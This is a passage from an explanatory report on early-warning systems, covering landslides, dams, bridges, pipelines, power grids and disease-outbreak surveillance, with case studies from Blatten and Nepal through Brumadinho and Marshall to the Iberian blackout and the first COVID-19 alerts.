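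Researchers have since found other signals in the records. *Seismic precursors to the Blatten, Switzerland landslide revealed by unsupervised machine learning* describes software that sorted 20 days of ground vibrations into groups without being told what to look for. It separated rockfalls from the sliding of the glacier, which sped up in the last two days before the collapse. By then the village had been empty for a week. Longer-wavelength satellite radar also shows that the slope was unstable years earlier, but many mountainsides creep for decades without collapsing, and the village could not have stayed evacuated for years.

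Blatten was a small village to evacuate, it had people who knew the mountain, and the hazard took two weeks to develop. Nine days away from home was a small loss compared with 300 lives, so by the cost–loss rule even a modest chance of collapse justified the evacuation order. Swissinfo reports that another nearby glacier, the Oigschtchummun, is similar to the Birch Glacier in size and steepness and has also been thickening at its snout.

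### Nepal, August 2026

No one was monitoring the slope that collapsed near the Nepal-Tibet border on August 26, 2026. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal sent its disaster alert 38 minutes after the glacier collapse* (2026) describes the risk as knowable but unmonitored for years. A mass of rock and ice fell more than a kilometre. Friction melted some of the ice, and the mass became a torrent of mud. By September 2, police had counted 1,127 dead and 4,858 missing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nepal Flood Alert Sent 38 Minutes After Glacier Collapse, Exposing Early-Warning Gaps* (2026).

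Nepal had flood gauges on the rivers below. Belbase (2026) reports in *Nepal disaster was a warning to fix its early-warning system* that at 8:40 a.m. the gauge at the border recorded a water level of 1.62 metres, low and falling. The torrent destroyed it before the next reading, then destroyed two more gauges downstream whose last recorded levels were still below the warning thresholds. Engineers had set those thresholds for monsoon rain, which raises a river over hours.

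The forecasters in Kathmandu learned of the flood at 9:00, when a district office telephoned. They sent their first alerts at about 9:15, and 679,295 text messages went out within a minute.

| Place | Torrent | Lead time from the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Timure, near the border | Arrived at about 8:50 a.m. | None (over 20 minutes late) |
| Dhunge, Nuwakot district | Arrived shortly after 9:20 a.m. | Minutes |
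| Malekhu, about 100 km downstream | Level jumped at about 11:20 a.m. | About 2 hours |
| Devghat, about 170 km downstream | Peaked at 4 p.m. | Nearly 7 hours |

The texts went out 38 minutes after the collapse. The forecasters knew nothing for about the first 23 minutes, and preparing and approving the message took the other 15. Sending it at 9:00 would still have been too late for Timure, but it would have roughly doubled the warning time in Dhunge.

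A private phone call saved the staff of a veterinary hospital beside the river in Dhunge. *A Friend’s Call And An ‘Earful’ Saved Entire Team Of Veterinary Hospital* (Raj, 2026) reports that a friend upstream called the hospital's head, Nishant Sharma, at 9:15 to say a flood was coming, and Sharma went up to the terrace to watch. Five minutes later the friend called again and scolded him, and Sharma and his 12 colleagues ran uphill minutes before the water came. Officials with megaphones also had difficulty getting people to act in Devighat, further downstream. A survivor told The New Indian Express' *Nepal flood puts a human face on the Himalayas’ rising climate toll* that people at first expected another minor flood.

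Accounts differ on how much credit the official texts deserve. Belbase says the mass message saved many lives and that a school principal in Bidur moved 1,643 pupils to higher ground after the alert. But Rajendra Dawadi, the headmaster who evacuated 900 pupils, told Jessop and colleagues that waiting for an official alert would have killed them all. The two reports may describe the same school. The timings suggest calls mattered most near the source and texts further down, where there were hours to act on them.

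Belbase proposes adding a second trigger to every gauge that responds to how fast the water is rising, since the gauges already report six times an hour. That would help with many flash floods, but it would have added little here. At Malekhu the river rose almost 4 metres between two reports and crossed the ordinary red threshold anyway, and the gauges nearer the source never sent a reading that showed a rise.

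Software could instead have treated the loss of readings as a warning. Gauges on one river that stop reporting one after another, from upstream to downstream, are unlikely to have failed by chance. A shared communications fault could cause false alarms, as it did for ShakeAlert in December 2025, but a duty officer could phone a village to check.

The collapse may have given an even earlier signal, because a fall of that size shakes the ground. Waidyanatha's *Nepal's Bhotekoshi Disaster* (2026) lists seismic monitoring, river gauges, a forecasting agency, a national text service and two mobile networks among the parts of the system that existed that morning, and argues that the connections between them failed. No automatic warning crossed the border from the Tibetan side, where the collapse began. A flood had killed 18 people in the same gorge in July 2025, and Belbase found that Nepal had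 adopted no new procedures for acting on warnings in the 13 months between the two disasters.

### Brumadinho, January 2019

Dam I at the Córrego do Feijão mine, near Brumadinho in Brazil, had far more instruments than the Nepalese slope. The mining company Vale used it to hold back tailings, the wet waste left after processing iron ore. The dam collapsed at 12:28 p.m. on January 25, 2019, killing 270 people.

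*Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed account of the monitoring.

| Instrument | How often it gave readings | What it showed before the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Water-pressure gauges | Monthly; about half of them every 5 minutes from January 10, 2019 | Levels steady or slowly falling |
| Survey markers on the crest | About monthly | No clear trend |
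| Inclinometers | About every two months | No significant movement |
| Ground-based radar | Every 3 minutes | False movements of up to 700 mm a month; real ones of up to 14 mm on June 11, 2018, above a newly drilled drain; slight ones in January 2019 that the panel could not confirm |
| Satellite radar, which the panel analysed afterwards | Several times a quarter | Up to 36 mm of movement a year |

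Most of the false movements the radar recorded came from damp vegetation on the face of the dam. Drone footage from a week before the collapse showed no sign of trouble.

The panel concluded that the tailings were brittle. Iron oxide had bonded the grains, which made the material stiff until tiny internal movements and heavy rain broke the bonds. The wet tailings then behaved like a liquid, and the whole slope gave way in under 10 seconds. The panel judged the slow movement in the satellite images to be ordinary settling, so the inverse-velocity method would have had no acceleration to use.

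Others dispute this. Por Dentro de Minas, a local news site, reports that one of Vale's radar operators saw the movement speed up from December 2018. Vale replied that the radar was only a complementary tool. An inquiry by Brazil's lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados, included a section in its report on what the heading calls an attempt to discredit the radar. Vale commissioned the expert panel, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel* (2020). The national mining agency says that the company withheld information that could have prevented the disaster.

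Researchers who later reprocessed Sentinel-1 images with a technique suited to vegetated ground also found acceleration. They applied the inverse-velocity method at four places on the dam, and all four forecast periods included the day of the collapse. Three of them would already have overlapped 44 days before it. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers knew the date, chose places where the movement had sped up, and worked with total movements of less than 2 cm. At two of the four places, an early forecast was correct but became wrong when they added the next image. They found no acceleration at the one other dam they checked, but one dam is little evidence of how many false alarms the method would raise across all dams of this type.

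Two days before Vale's Dam I collapsed, executives at Vale and its auditor discussed by email inconsistent data from the dam's automatic sensors and five sensors that seemed not to be working, according to Reuters. In *Independent report confirms decrease in Dam I water level* (2019), Vale attributes the odd readings to wrong settings on 4 of 46 automated gauges and says the corrected data showed no danger. The auditor had rated the dam low risk in July 2018, according to a Brazilian government accident report. On the official scoring sheet, the dam received no risk points for monitoring because it had the instruments its design called for. The score did not depend on whether those instruments could detect the way the dam was likely to fail.

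The last step of the warning chain was also missing. Cristiano Campidelli, a federal police officer, says that in drills Vale told workers they would have 8 to 15 minutes to walk calmly to the meeting point after the siren sounded, although the company knew that the siren did not work and that workers would have less than a minute (Por Dentro de Minas (2024)). Even a working, fully automatic siren would have saved few of the people closest to the dam. To protect them, Vale would have had to move its offices and canteen out of the path of a collapse beforehand.

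Two weeks later, the authorities evacuated people below another Vale dam, Sul Superior, because a nearby pit wall was moving. Part of the wall slid into the pit that May, and the dam held. Strictly speaking, the evacuation was a false alarm, but officials had just seen Dam I fail in 10 seconds and had good reason not to wait for clearer data.

### Telling damage from weather on a bridge

Every bridge vibrates at natural frequencies that depend on its stiffness and mass. Damage reduces stiffness, and frequency varies with the square root of stiffness, so a 10% loss of stiffness lowers the frequency by about 5%. Accelerometers can measure such a change, but temperature and traffic also change the frequency, because heat softens steel and asphalt and a queue of lorries adds mass.

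Weather changed the main vibration frequencies of the Z24 bridge in Switzerland more than deliberate damage did. Engineers monitored the bridge for most of a year, then damaged it step by step before its demolition in 1998. The weather alone had changed the frequencies by more than 10%, partly because the asphalt stiffened in freezing weather.

The usual solution is software that learns how the healthy bridge responds to the weather. Suppose that in its first year a bridge vibrates at 4.00 hertz (cycles a second) at 10°C, and 0.01 hertz slower for each extra degree, with a typical scatter of 0.02 hertz. A reading of 3.85 hertz at 25°C matches the model's prediction. The same reading at 10°C is 0.15 hertz too low, more than seven times the usual scatter, and should prompt an inspection. A test such as CUSUM can add up smaller gaps between readings and predictions over weeks.

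When a structure has hundreds of sensors, engineers often use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress the readings into a few numbers and then rebuild them. Trained only on data from the healthy structure, it rebuilds normal combinations of heat, traffic and vibration well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large rebuilding error triggers an alarm. Traffic is harder to correct for than temperature because few bridges have equipment to weigh each vehicle. One approach compares neighbouring girders as the same lorry crosses, since the lorry's weight cannot explain a drop in one girder's usual share of the load.

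These models learn from healthy bridges because too few bridges have collapsed to provide training data. A model that detects smoke can train on thousands of pictures, but no agency has recordings of a thousand similar bridges failing, and each bridge has its own design and repairs. Engineers can simulate damage on a computer or in a laboratory, but a model trained on simulated damage may not work on a real bridge.

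Software that learns only what is normal has weaknesses. If a bridge was already cracked when the sensors went in, the software treats the crack as normal. It flags the effects of a heatwave beyond anything in its training data as damage. If engineers keep retraining the model, it can start classifying a slow decline as normal. A small crack in a vital part may also barely change how the whole bridge vibrates, so a strain gauge beside a known weak point can be more useful than many accelerometers elsewhere.

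False alarms would be common even with a good model. Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 bridges, each raising a false alarm every two years, and one bridge in 5,000 comes close to collapse each year. The agency would make about 2,500 needless inspections for each bridge that came close to collapse. At $5,000 each, those inspections would cost $12.5 million, which would still be worthwhile if the system caught the danger and a collapse would cost more.

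### Closing a bridge in time

Clear published cases of an automatic alarm closing a bridge that then fell are hard to find. The best evidence comes from bridges with known defects that engineers were already tracking. In August 2020 the local council closed Hammersmith Bridge in west London, which was already closed to cars, to pedestrians too because cracks in its iron supports had grown in a heatwave. It reopened to pedestrians in July 2021 after further investigation. In Berlin, the operator closed a motorway bridge in March 2025 when a crack it had known about for years widened, and demolished the bridge within weeks. Neither bridge fell, so nobody can say whether the closures prevented a disaster.

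Police closed the Hongqi bridge in Sichuan, China, on November 10, 2025, after cracks appeared in nearby slopes and roads and the mountainside began to shift. A landslide brought down part of the bridge the next day, and nobody died. News reports attribute the warning to the visible cracks and ground movement rather than to a sensor on the bridge.

Some bridges have failed before warning sensors were installed. In 2017, engineers from the Polytechnic University of Milan recommended permanent monitoring of the Morandi bridge in Genoa, but the operator had not installed it when the bridge collapsed in August 2018, killing 43 people. Part of the Carola Bridge in Dresden fell without warning at about 3 a.m. one day in September 2024, when it was empty. Corrosion had cracked the steel cables inside the concrete. Engineers then fitted the remaining spans with acoustic sensors to detect snapping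 wires.

Many bridges fail for reasons that a model of their vibrations cannot predict. On March 26, 2024, a container ship lost power and drifted towards the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The crew's radio warning reached the police, who stopped traffic shortly before the ship hit a pier and brought the bridge down. The police did not have time to clear the road crew working on the bridge, and six of the workers died.

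## Why have control-room alarms failed on pipelines and power grids?

Pipelines and power grids have far more sensors than most slopes or bridges, and trained operators monitor them day and night, but alarms can still fail them. In 2010, staff explained away alarms on a Michigan pipeline for 17 hours. In 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio power-grid control room stopped working, and staff took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well.

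### From sensor to operator

Sensors along a pipeline or grid measure quantities such as pressure, flow and voltage, and send the readings to a central computer every few seconds. When a reading crosses a preset limit, the software sounds an alarm and shows a message on the operator's screen. Guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers defines an alarm as a signal that a problem requires the operator to act. In most control rooms, an operator judges whether the problem is real and decides what to do.

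Leak detection software usually compares the volume of oil entering a pipeline with the volume coming out. The Michigan line carried about 11.9 million gallons (45 million litres) a day, or 8,300 gallons a minute. A leak of 1% would lose about 400 gallons in five minutes, which small meter errors could hide, but about 10,000 gallons in two hours. The software therefore compared the volumes over five minutes to catch large leaks, and over 20 minutes and two hours to catch smaller ones.

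The balance is reliable only when the pipe is full. If the pressure drops, some of the oil can turn to vapour and leave a bubble, a condition engineers call column separation. Oil pumped in then fills the gap instead of pushing oil out, so the balance falls short just as it would with a leak.

### Marshall, Michigan, July 2010

On July 25, 2010, the oil pipeline Line 6B burst in a wetland near Marshall. The Canadian company Enbridge operated it from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official investigation, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), is the fullest account of what followed.

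| Time | What the instruments showed | How staff explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58 to 6:03 p.m. | At least 11 alarms, including a severe leak alarm | A planned shutdown and column separation |
| Overnight | Leak alarm cleared; pressure at Marshall stayed at zero | Column separation |
| 4:04 to 5:03 a.m., first restart | Repeated leak alarms; almost no pressure beyond Marshall | The line had drained and needed more oil |
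| 7:20 to 7:52 a.m., second restart | The same | Severe column separation |

The pipe burst in the last minute of the shutdown, when operators expected odd pressure readings. The leak alarm then cleared by itself because the oil had stopped flowing and the software had no imbalance left to detect. The shift lead who took over that evening told investigators that nobody had mentioned the alarm.

Enbridge's rules required operators to stop pumping if they could not resolve a column separation within 10 minutes. During the first restart, the staff followed an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time, and pumped for about an hour. By the end, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons in total. The operator told a colleague that the line had either drained badly "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." A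 supervisor approved a second restart.

At 10:16 a.m. a shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the line near Marshall. The manager thought it unnecessary, saying "We haven't had any phone calls", and had no objection to a third restart. Residents had been calling 911 about a strong smell since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had looked for a natural gas leak and found none, and neither they nor the 911 operators contacted Enbridge. At 11:17 a.m. a gas company worker told the control room that oil was running into a creek, and Enbridge began closing valves within about a minute.

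The spill came to 843,444 gallons (3.2 million litres). Enbridge had pumped 81% of it into the broken pipe during the two restarts. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by 2012.

The operators had some reason to blame the alarms on column separation. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports three column separations on the line in the previous 12 months, and quotes a pipeline safety expert's estimate that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. But the NTSB found that leak alarms on Line 6B were rare and that column separation was unlikely around Marshall because the land was so flat.

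Even a 1% chance of a rupture would have justified a check. If stopping to look could have avoided only a quarter of the $767 million loss, the expected saving at that probability would have been about $1.9 million, far more than it costs to send someone to walk along a pipe.

The failed restart should also have made a rupture seem more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that column separation was 99 times as likely as a rupture beforehand, and that an hour of pumping fails to restore the pressure in 2% of column separations and in every rupture. After an hour of pumping without restoring the pressure, the chance of a rupture would have risen from 1% to about 34%.

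The control room had no good way of combining such evidence. A specialist analyst was supposed to judge only whether the leak alarm was valid, but also proposed a cause and a remedy, and the supervisor deferred to the analyst. Staff told investigators that they had become used to exceeding the 10-minute limit. Enbridge had trained its operators individually, so the people making this decision had never practised it as a team.

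### The 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio cut electricity to an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report*. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, froze shortly after 2:14 p.m. The main computer running it failed at 2:41 p.m., and the system transferred its programs, including the frozen alarm software, to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. The computer staff received automatic pages about the failures but did not tell the control room. They restarted the main computer at 3:08 p.m. and believed they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the operators that the alarms worked, and the alarms were still frozen.

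Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m. All three were within their emergency limits, and the first was at 44% of its limit. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The operators saw no alarms and assumed the grid was stable. When a neighbouring utility called about a brief fault on one line, an operator dismissed the report because FirstEnergy's own system showed nothing. The operators did not tell the computer staff about the missing alarms until 3:42 p.m., and the wider collapse began about 24 minutes later.

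Operators in a second control room, at the regional grid coordinator, should also have noticed. Their software for calculating whether the grid could survive the loss of another line was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 4:04 p.m. They did receive signals that FirstEnergy's equipment had disconnected, but they would have had to look up which line each signal referred to, and they missed the signals.

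FirstEnergy's system did not warn operators when its alarm software failed. Engineers can have such software send a regular signal, say every 30 seconds, to a separate device that sounds if the signal stops. A frozen program may still send the signal, so a better test is to feed it a false fault every few minutes and check that it produces an alarm. The operators could also have tested their screens whenever a phone call contradicted them, which would have been simpler.

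### Alarm floods

Alarms can also fail because there are too many of them. IChemE's guidance describes an alarm flood as more alarms than operators can effectively manage, such as more than ten in ten minutes. The Marshall rupture set off a flood by that measure. The operator received at least 11 alarms in about five minutes and was also responsible for three other pipelines.

Industry standards set alarm targets for each operator. *Alarm Management by Numbers*, from Emerson, which sells control systems, lists a target average of one or two alarms every ten minutes and says more than three calls for action. Alarm floods should take up less than 1% of the time. Roughly 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

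Many control rooms have missed these targets. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) studied 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants. In normal operation, about a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, about a quarter averaged one or two, and the rest, more than 40%, averaged more. The study is over 20 years old, so today's figures may differ.

The share of alarms given high priority matters most in an alarm flood. Suppose 100 alarms arrive together and an operator needs a minute for each. If five have high priority, the operator can deal with those five in five minutes. If 40 do, the most urgent one might wait 40 minutes.

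Engineers rank alarms by reviewing them one by one. Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts* suggests asking what the abnormal situation is, what the operator should do, how quickly, and what happens if the operator doesn't act. An alarm that requires no action should become an ordinary message or be removed.

Software can then reduce the number of alarms that reach the screen. *Alarm System Management*, from the trade forum Instrumentation Tools, lists common methods, including grouping related alarms and marking the first to arrive, hiding a "high" alarm once the "very high" one sounds, and letting operators temporarily set aside, or "shelve", a nuisance alarm. A short delay, or a gap between the level that starts an alarm and the level that clears it, stops a reading that hovers around its limit from setting off dozens of alarms.

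Some systems also hide alarms that are normal in a particular operating mode, such as low-pressure alarms during a shutdown. At Marshall, that would have hidden some of the first signs of the rupture. Grouping related alarms would have worked better there, because a sudden pressure drop, a station shutdown and a leak alarm at the same place within minutes are consistent with a burst pipe. Enbridge's written procedures already required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls after three such signs, but a busy operator had to count them. The NTSB recommended that Enbridge keep its leak detection accurate during shutdowns, restarts and column separation.

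### What AI leak detection has achieved

AI could in principle learn to tell a leak from column separation, but laboratory scores can overstate how well it would work. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) retested software for pipelines that carry liquid and gas together, using operating conditions absent from its training data. The software raised false alarms in 34.1% of the periods without a leak and missed 10.2% of the leaks. A neural network with similar overall accuracy had a false alarm rate of 16.4%.

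If the first program checked one period every minute, it would raise about 490 false alarms a day, or 3.4 every ten minutes. That alone would exceed the action level in Emerson's table. The test shows that software with near-perfect scores can do much worse when conditions change, though it doesn't show how the software would perform on a working pipeline. If a vendor's own accuracy figure is the only one available, a buyer should ask whether the vendor tested the software under conditions absent from the training data.

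US rules leave much of this assessment to pipeline operators. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Leak detection* requires an effective system on pipelines that carry hazardous liquids without gas, and operators must evaluate it using factors such as the pipeline's length, the speed of detection and the history of leaks.

AI has made more progress in daily use at finding methane leaks from space. Methane absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light, so plumes show up in satellite images, but some rocks and buildings look similar. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025) reports that software developed for the UN's methane alert system cut false alarms on test images from more than 79,000 to about 5,600. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) estimates that another detector reports about one false plume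 in every 14 images, each covering 120 km by 120 km. The estimate is cautious because it counts every unconfirmed detection as false.

These systems are slower than a pipeline alarm and still involve people. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) describes a program that processes images from a NASA instrument every day and sends likely leaks to analysts. On February 24, 2026, it detected a very large leak from February 21, and the team told the UN the same day. A warning after three days is useful for a leak that might otherwise continue for months, but much too late for a burst oil pipeline. In all three cases, the developers measured their own systems.

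Simulations, such as Hoseinpour and colleagues' test of their price-based outage detector, are weaker evidence of how software would perform in a grid control room because they cannot establish how many false alarms operators would face. In *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System*, Liu, Chu and Feng (2026) reviewed 198 studies of automated emergency response across many hazards and found limited verification of the decision-making algorithms.

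### Protection that acts without a person

Some grid faults can destroy equipment within seconds, so engineers leave them to automatic devices called protective relays instead of operators. The relays measure current, voltage or frequency and disconnect a line, transformer or power station when a reading stays beyond a limit for a set time. Engineers choose the limit and the time beforehand.

A second kind of protection disconnects some customers to save supply for the rest. When power stations cannot meet demand, the grid's frequency falls below its normal level, which is 50 hertz in Europe, and relays cut those customers off to restore the balance. In July 2021, a fault separated Spain and Portugal from the rest of the European grid for about an hour. Some customers lost power, but the system suffered no major damage, according to the *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia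 from Continental Europe*, published by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators.

On April 28, 2025, automatic protection spread a failure across Spain and Portugal. More than 50 million people lost power, some in Spain for as long as 16 hours. The sequence below comes from *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's full report.

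| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 p.m. | Voltage starts to rise in many places |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | The two countries begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Relays disconnect the alternating-current lines to France |
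| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Many of the power stations had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. When relays disconnected a station because the voltage was too high, it stopped absorbing reactive power and the voltage rose further, which disconnected more stations. Wind and solar plants made the problem worse because most absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output and did not absorb more as the voltage rose.

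The relay settings also left too little margin above the grid's permitted voltage. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, and some power stations were allowed to disconnect above that level. The panel found that some relays had limits below the required level, and that some disconnected at once instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. A plant's owner pays for damaged equipment if the limit is too high, but bears only a small part of the cost of a blackout if it is too low. Owners therefore have reason to prefer settings that protect their equipment, even when those settings endanger the grid.

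The devices that cut off customers worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse, because they were built to respond to low frequency rather than high voltage. Cutting off customers also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage, but operators in Spain had to switch them on by hand. The operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, and at 12:32 p.m. only about 58% of the capacity was connected. They had no time to switch on the rest. The panel recommends controlling these reactors automatically, which would reduce human involvement at the moment of danger, and wants people to check the settings more carefully beforehand.

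The panel did not assign legal responsibility. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports that Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, which had a representative on the panel, denied any wrongdoing. The panel's other recommendations, all voluntary, include that grid companies investigate every unexpected disconnection of a power station on ordinary days. If a relay disconnects a station too early during a small disturbance, companies can find the faulty setting while the rest of the grid can still cope with the loss.

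## How early do machines detect disease outbreaks?

Health officials usually have days or weeks to respond to an outbreak, far longer than the operators of a pipeline or power grid have. But the early signs are much harder to recognise, because a new disease often starts with a few patients whose symptoms look like those of ordinary infections. Software can find these cases only after somebody has written about them in a hospital record, an official notice or a newspaper.

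### Counting cases and reading the news

One of the two ways health agencies look for outbreaks is indicator-based surveillance, which counts the cases that clinics and laboratories report and compares the total with the level expected for that place and time of year. Software can raise an alarm when one week's total is far above that level, or use the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method to catch a smaller excess that lasts.

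This works well for familiar diseases, but cases of a new one can go unnoticed among them. Suppose a city's hospitals treat about 400 people a week for pneumonia in winter, with a standard deviation of 20, and the alarm threshold is 460. If a new disease adds seven patients in its first week and that number doubles every week, the total doesn't pass 460 until the fifth week, when the new disease adds 112. Reporting delays push the alarm even later.

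Doctors may notice an outbreak sooner, because the patients have something odd in common. In Wuhan, officials linked most of the first 27 patients they announced to one seafood market. The *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (Bloodworth, Breton and Gully, 2021) describes the second method, event-based surveillance, as a search through reports, stories and rumours for events that could seriously threaten public health. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN agency for health, attributes the detection of about 60% of outbreaks to informal sources, according to *EventEpi* (Abbood, Ullrich and colleagues, 2020).

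Until 2007, WHO could act only on official information. The revised International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, then allowed it to ask governments to verify unofficial reports, including rumours.

### From article to alert

One of the oldest event-based systems is Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which dates from the late 1990s. According to the Government of Canada's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021), its software collects about 7,000 articles a day in nine languages and discards half. Analysts read the other 3,500, publish 1,000 to 1,500 in a database, and pick five to ten for a daily report. Most systems follow similar steps.

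Software searches news sites for disease names and for combinations of symptoms. Valentin, Mercier and colleagues (2020) report in *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* that PADI-web, a French system for animal diseases, found 275 relevant articles about COVID-19 in the first weeks of the outbreak. Symptom searches found just over half of them. Searches for other diseases found the rest, often because a journalist had compared the new illness with bird flu or reported that doctors had ruled bird flu out.

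**Translation.** Machine translation lets a small team read news from many countries, but the results can be rough. ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), one of the first COVID-19 alerts, quotes a translated order to Wuhan's hospitals that there should be "no refusal to be pushed or pushed". The order presumably meant that hospitals must not turn patients away.

**Classification.** Software labels each article with a disease and a place and estimates its relevance. Older programs match keywords, and newer ones learn from articles that people have already sorted. *Dissemination of information in event-based surveillance, a case study of Avian Influenza* found that 83% of PADI-web's reports on bird flu were relevant, compared with 71% of reports from HealthMap, a system at Boston Children's Hospital. Software can also miscount cases. If one article gives 27 cases in total and the next gives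 30, a program that reads the second figure as new cases will count 57.

A single news agency story can appear on hundreds of websites, so software removes duplicates by grouping articles with nearly identical wording. If it groups articles too readily, it can hide an update in which only the number of cases has changed.

**Human review.** Analysts check what remains against other sources. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the South Korean disease agency's dashboard collected 99,945 items from June to October 2023. Eight trained staff narrowed them to 2,844 signals and then to 425 events that might threaten the country. They shared 96 of those events outside the agency.

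### The first COVID-19 alerts

On the evening of December 30, 2019, an urgent notice from Wuhan's health authority about pneumonia of unknown cause began circulating on the Chinese internet. At least 12 hours later, several systems in North America detected it at nearly the same time. These alerts are usually dated December 30, but by then it was December 31 in Wuhan, which is 13 hours ahead of Boston in winter.

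| System | Boston time | Wuhan time | What it sent | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPHIN | 10:30 p.m., December 30 | 11:30 a.m., December 31 | News links to Canadian officials the next morning | An analyst on duty found the signal |
| HealthMap | 11:12 p.m., December 30 | 12:12 p.m., December 31 | A brief public alert about unidentified pneumonia, rated 3 out of 5 | None before release |
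| ProMED | 11:59 p.m., December 30 | 12:59 p.m., December 31 | Translated news about 27 cases, seven of them critical, with an editor's comments | People found, checked and wrote it |
| BlueDot | December 31, hour not reported | Not known | A warning to clients | Medical experts reviewed the software's results |

HealthMap's software sent the first public alert outside China, but its researchers took days to recognise the alert's importance, according to the Associated Press. Serious diseases score 4 or 5 on HealthMap's scale.

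ProMED is an email service on which volunteer health professionals share news of outbreaks. One of its editors, the New York epidemiologist Marjorie Pollack, had started work about four hours before HealthMap's alert, after a contact forwarded a Chinese social media post. Seeking confirmation, her team found that a Chinese business reporter had phoned Wuhan's health hotline and learned that the leaked notice was genuine. ProMED's post gave no numerical rating. Its editor compared the online chatter with the rumours that preceded SARS, the coronavirus epidemic of 2003, and asked whether laboratories had ruled out other causes. The post reached about 80,000 subscribers, according to the Hoover Institution's *National Security Task Force May 2021 Report* (2021).

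*AI sent first coronavirus alert, but underestimated the danger* (The Next Web, 2020) reports that HealthMap and ProMED both sent warnings of COVID-19 before BlueDot, the Canadian company often credited with the first. BlueDot advertises that it was nine days ahead of WHO, counting to a WHO statement of January 9. But WHO's country office learned of the cases on December 31, and WHO asked China for more information the next day, according to WHO (2020). WHO posted a notice on its secure website for governments on January 5.

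The one-day lead over the official announcement that Valentin and colleagues credit to ProMED seems to be an effect of time zones. ProMED's post already quoted an official report of the 27 cases, which had come out on December 31 in China.

None of the systems detected the outbreak before people in Wuhan did. The first known patient fell ill around December 1. On December 30, Li Wenliang, a doctor in the city, warned former classmates, and the authorities summoned him for questioning hours later. Canada's reviewers saw no evidence that GPHIN could have found the outbreak sooner, which suggests there was little online to find. An earlier announcement in Wuhan could have gained days or weeks, far more than the minutes that faster software would have gained.

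Software may have helped more in predicting where the disease would spread next. In early January, BlueDot's founder Kamran Khan and the physician Isaac Bogoch used airline data to identify the places outside mainland China that received the most travellers from Wuhan. Thailand, Japan and Hong Kong ranked highest, and cases appeared there within days.

### Testing with hindsight

BlueDot had published a test of its method six months before the pandemic. University of Toronto Magazine's *A Sentinel for Global Health* describes the design. The team ran its software on news articles from July 2017 to June 2018, drawn from 25,000 sources in 100 languages, and compared the results with WHO's outbreak reports for the same period. WHO had reported 37 outbreaks. The media had covered 33 of them, and the software flagged 31, or 84% of WHO's total, an average of 43 days before the official notice.

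The average covers only the outbreaks that the software found. Counting the six it missed as zero days of lead would cut the average to 36 days. Using the WHO notice as the baseline also favors the software, because WHO checks a report before publishing it. Some early news stories may have quoted a health ministry that already knew about the outbreak.

The test also began with a list of real outbreaks. An analyst in 2017 had no such list and would have seen each early article among many others about outbreaks that soon died out. If the software had flagged 50 articles a day, or 18,250 a year, including ten early reports of each of the 31 outbreaks, only 310 of the flagged articles (1.7%) would have been early warnings of an outbreak that WHO later reported.

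Old news can also look more significant in hindsight than it was. In late 2019, newspapers in at least a dozen countries reported unexplained respiratory illness, much of it in schools. Most of it was probably flu and other common infections, but someone searching those reports now might mistake it for early COVID-19.

South Korea's figures are stronger evidence because staff recorded each detection date at the time. WHO posted 20 events on its secure site over those five months. The Korean team had found eight of these 5 to 41 days earlier, about 20 days earlier on average. It learned of seven from WHO and did not class the other five as threats to South Korea. An earlier detection date still doesn't mean that anyone used the extra days.

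### Google Flu Trends

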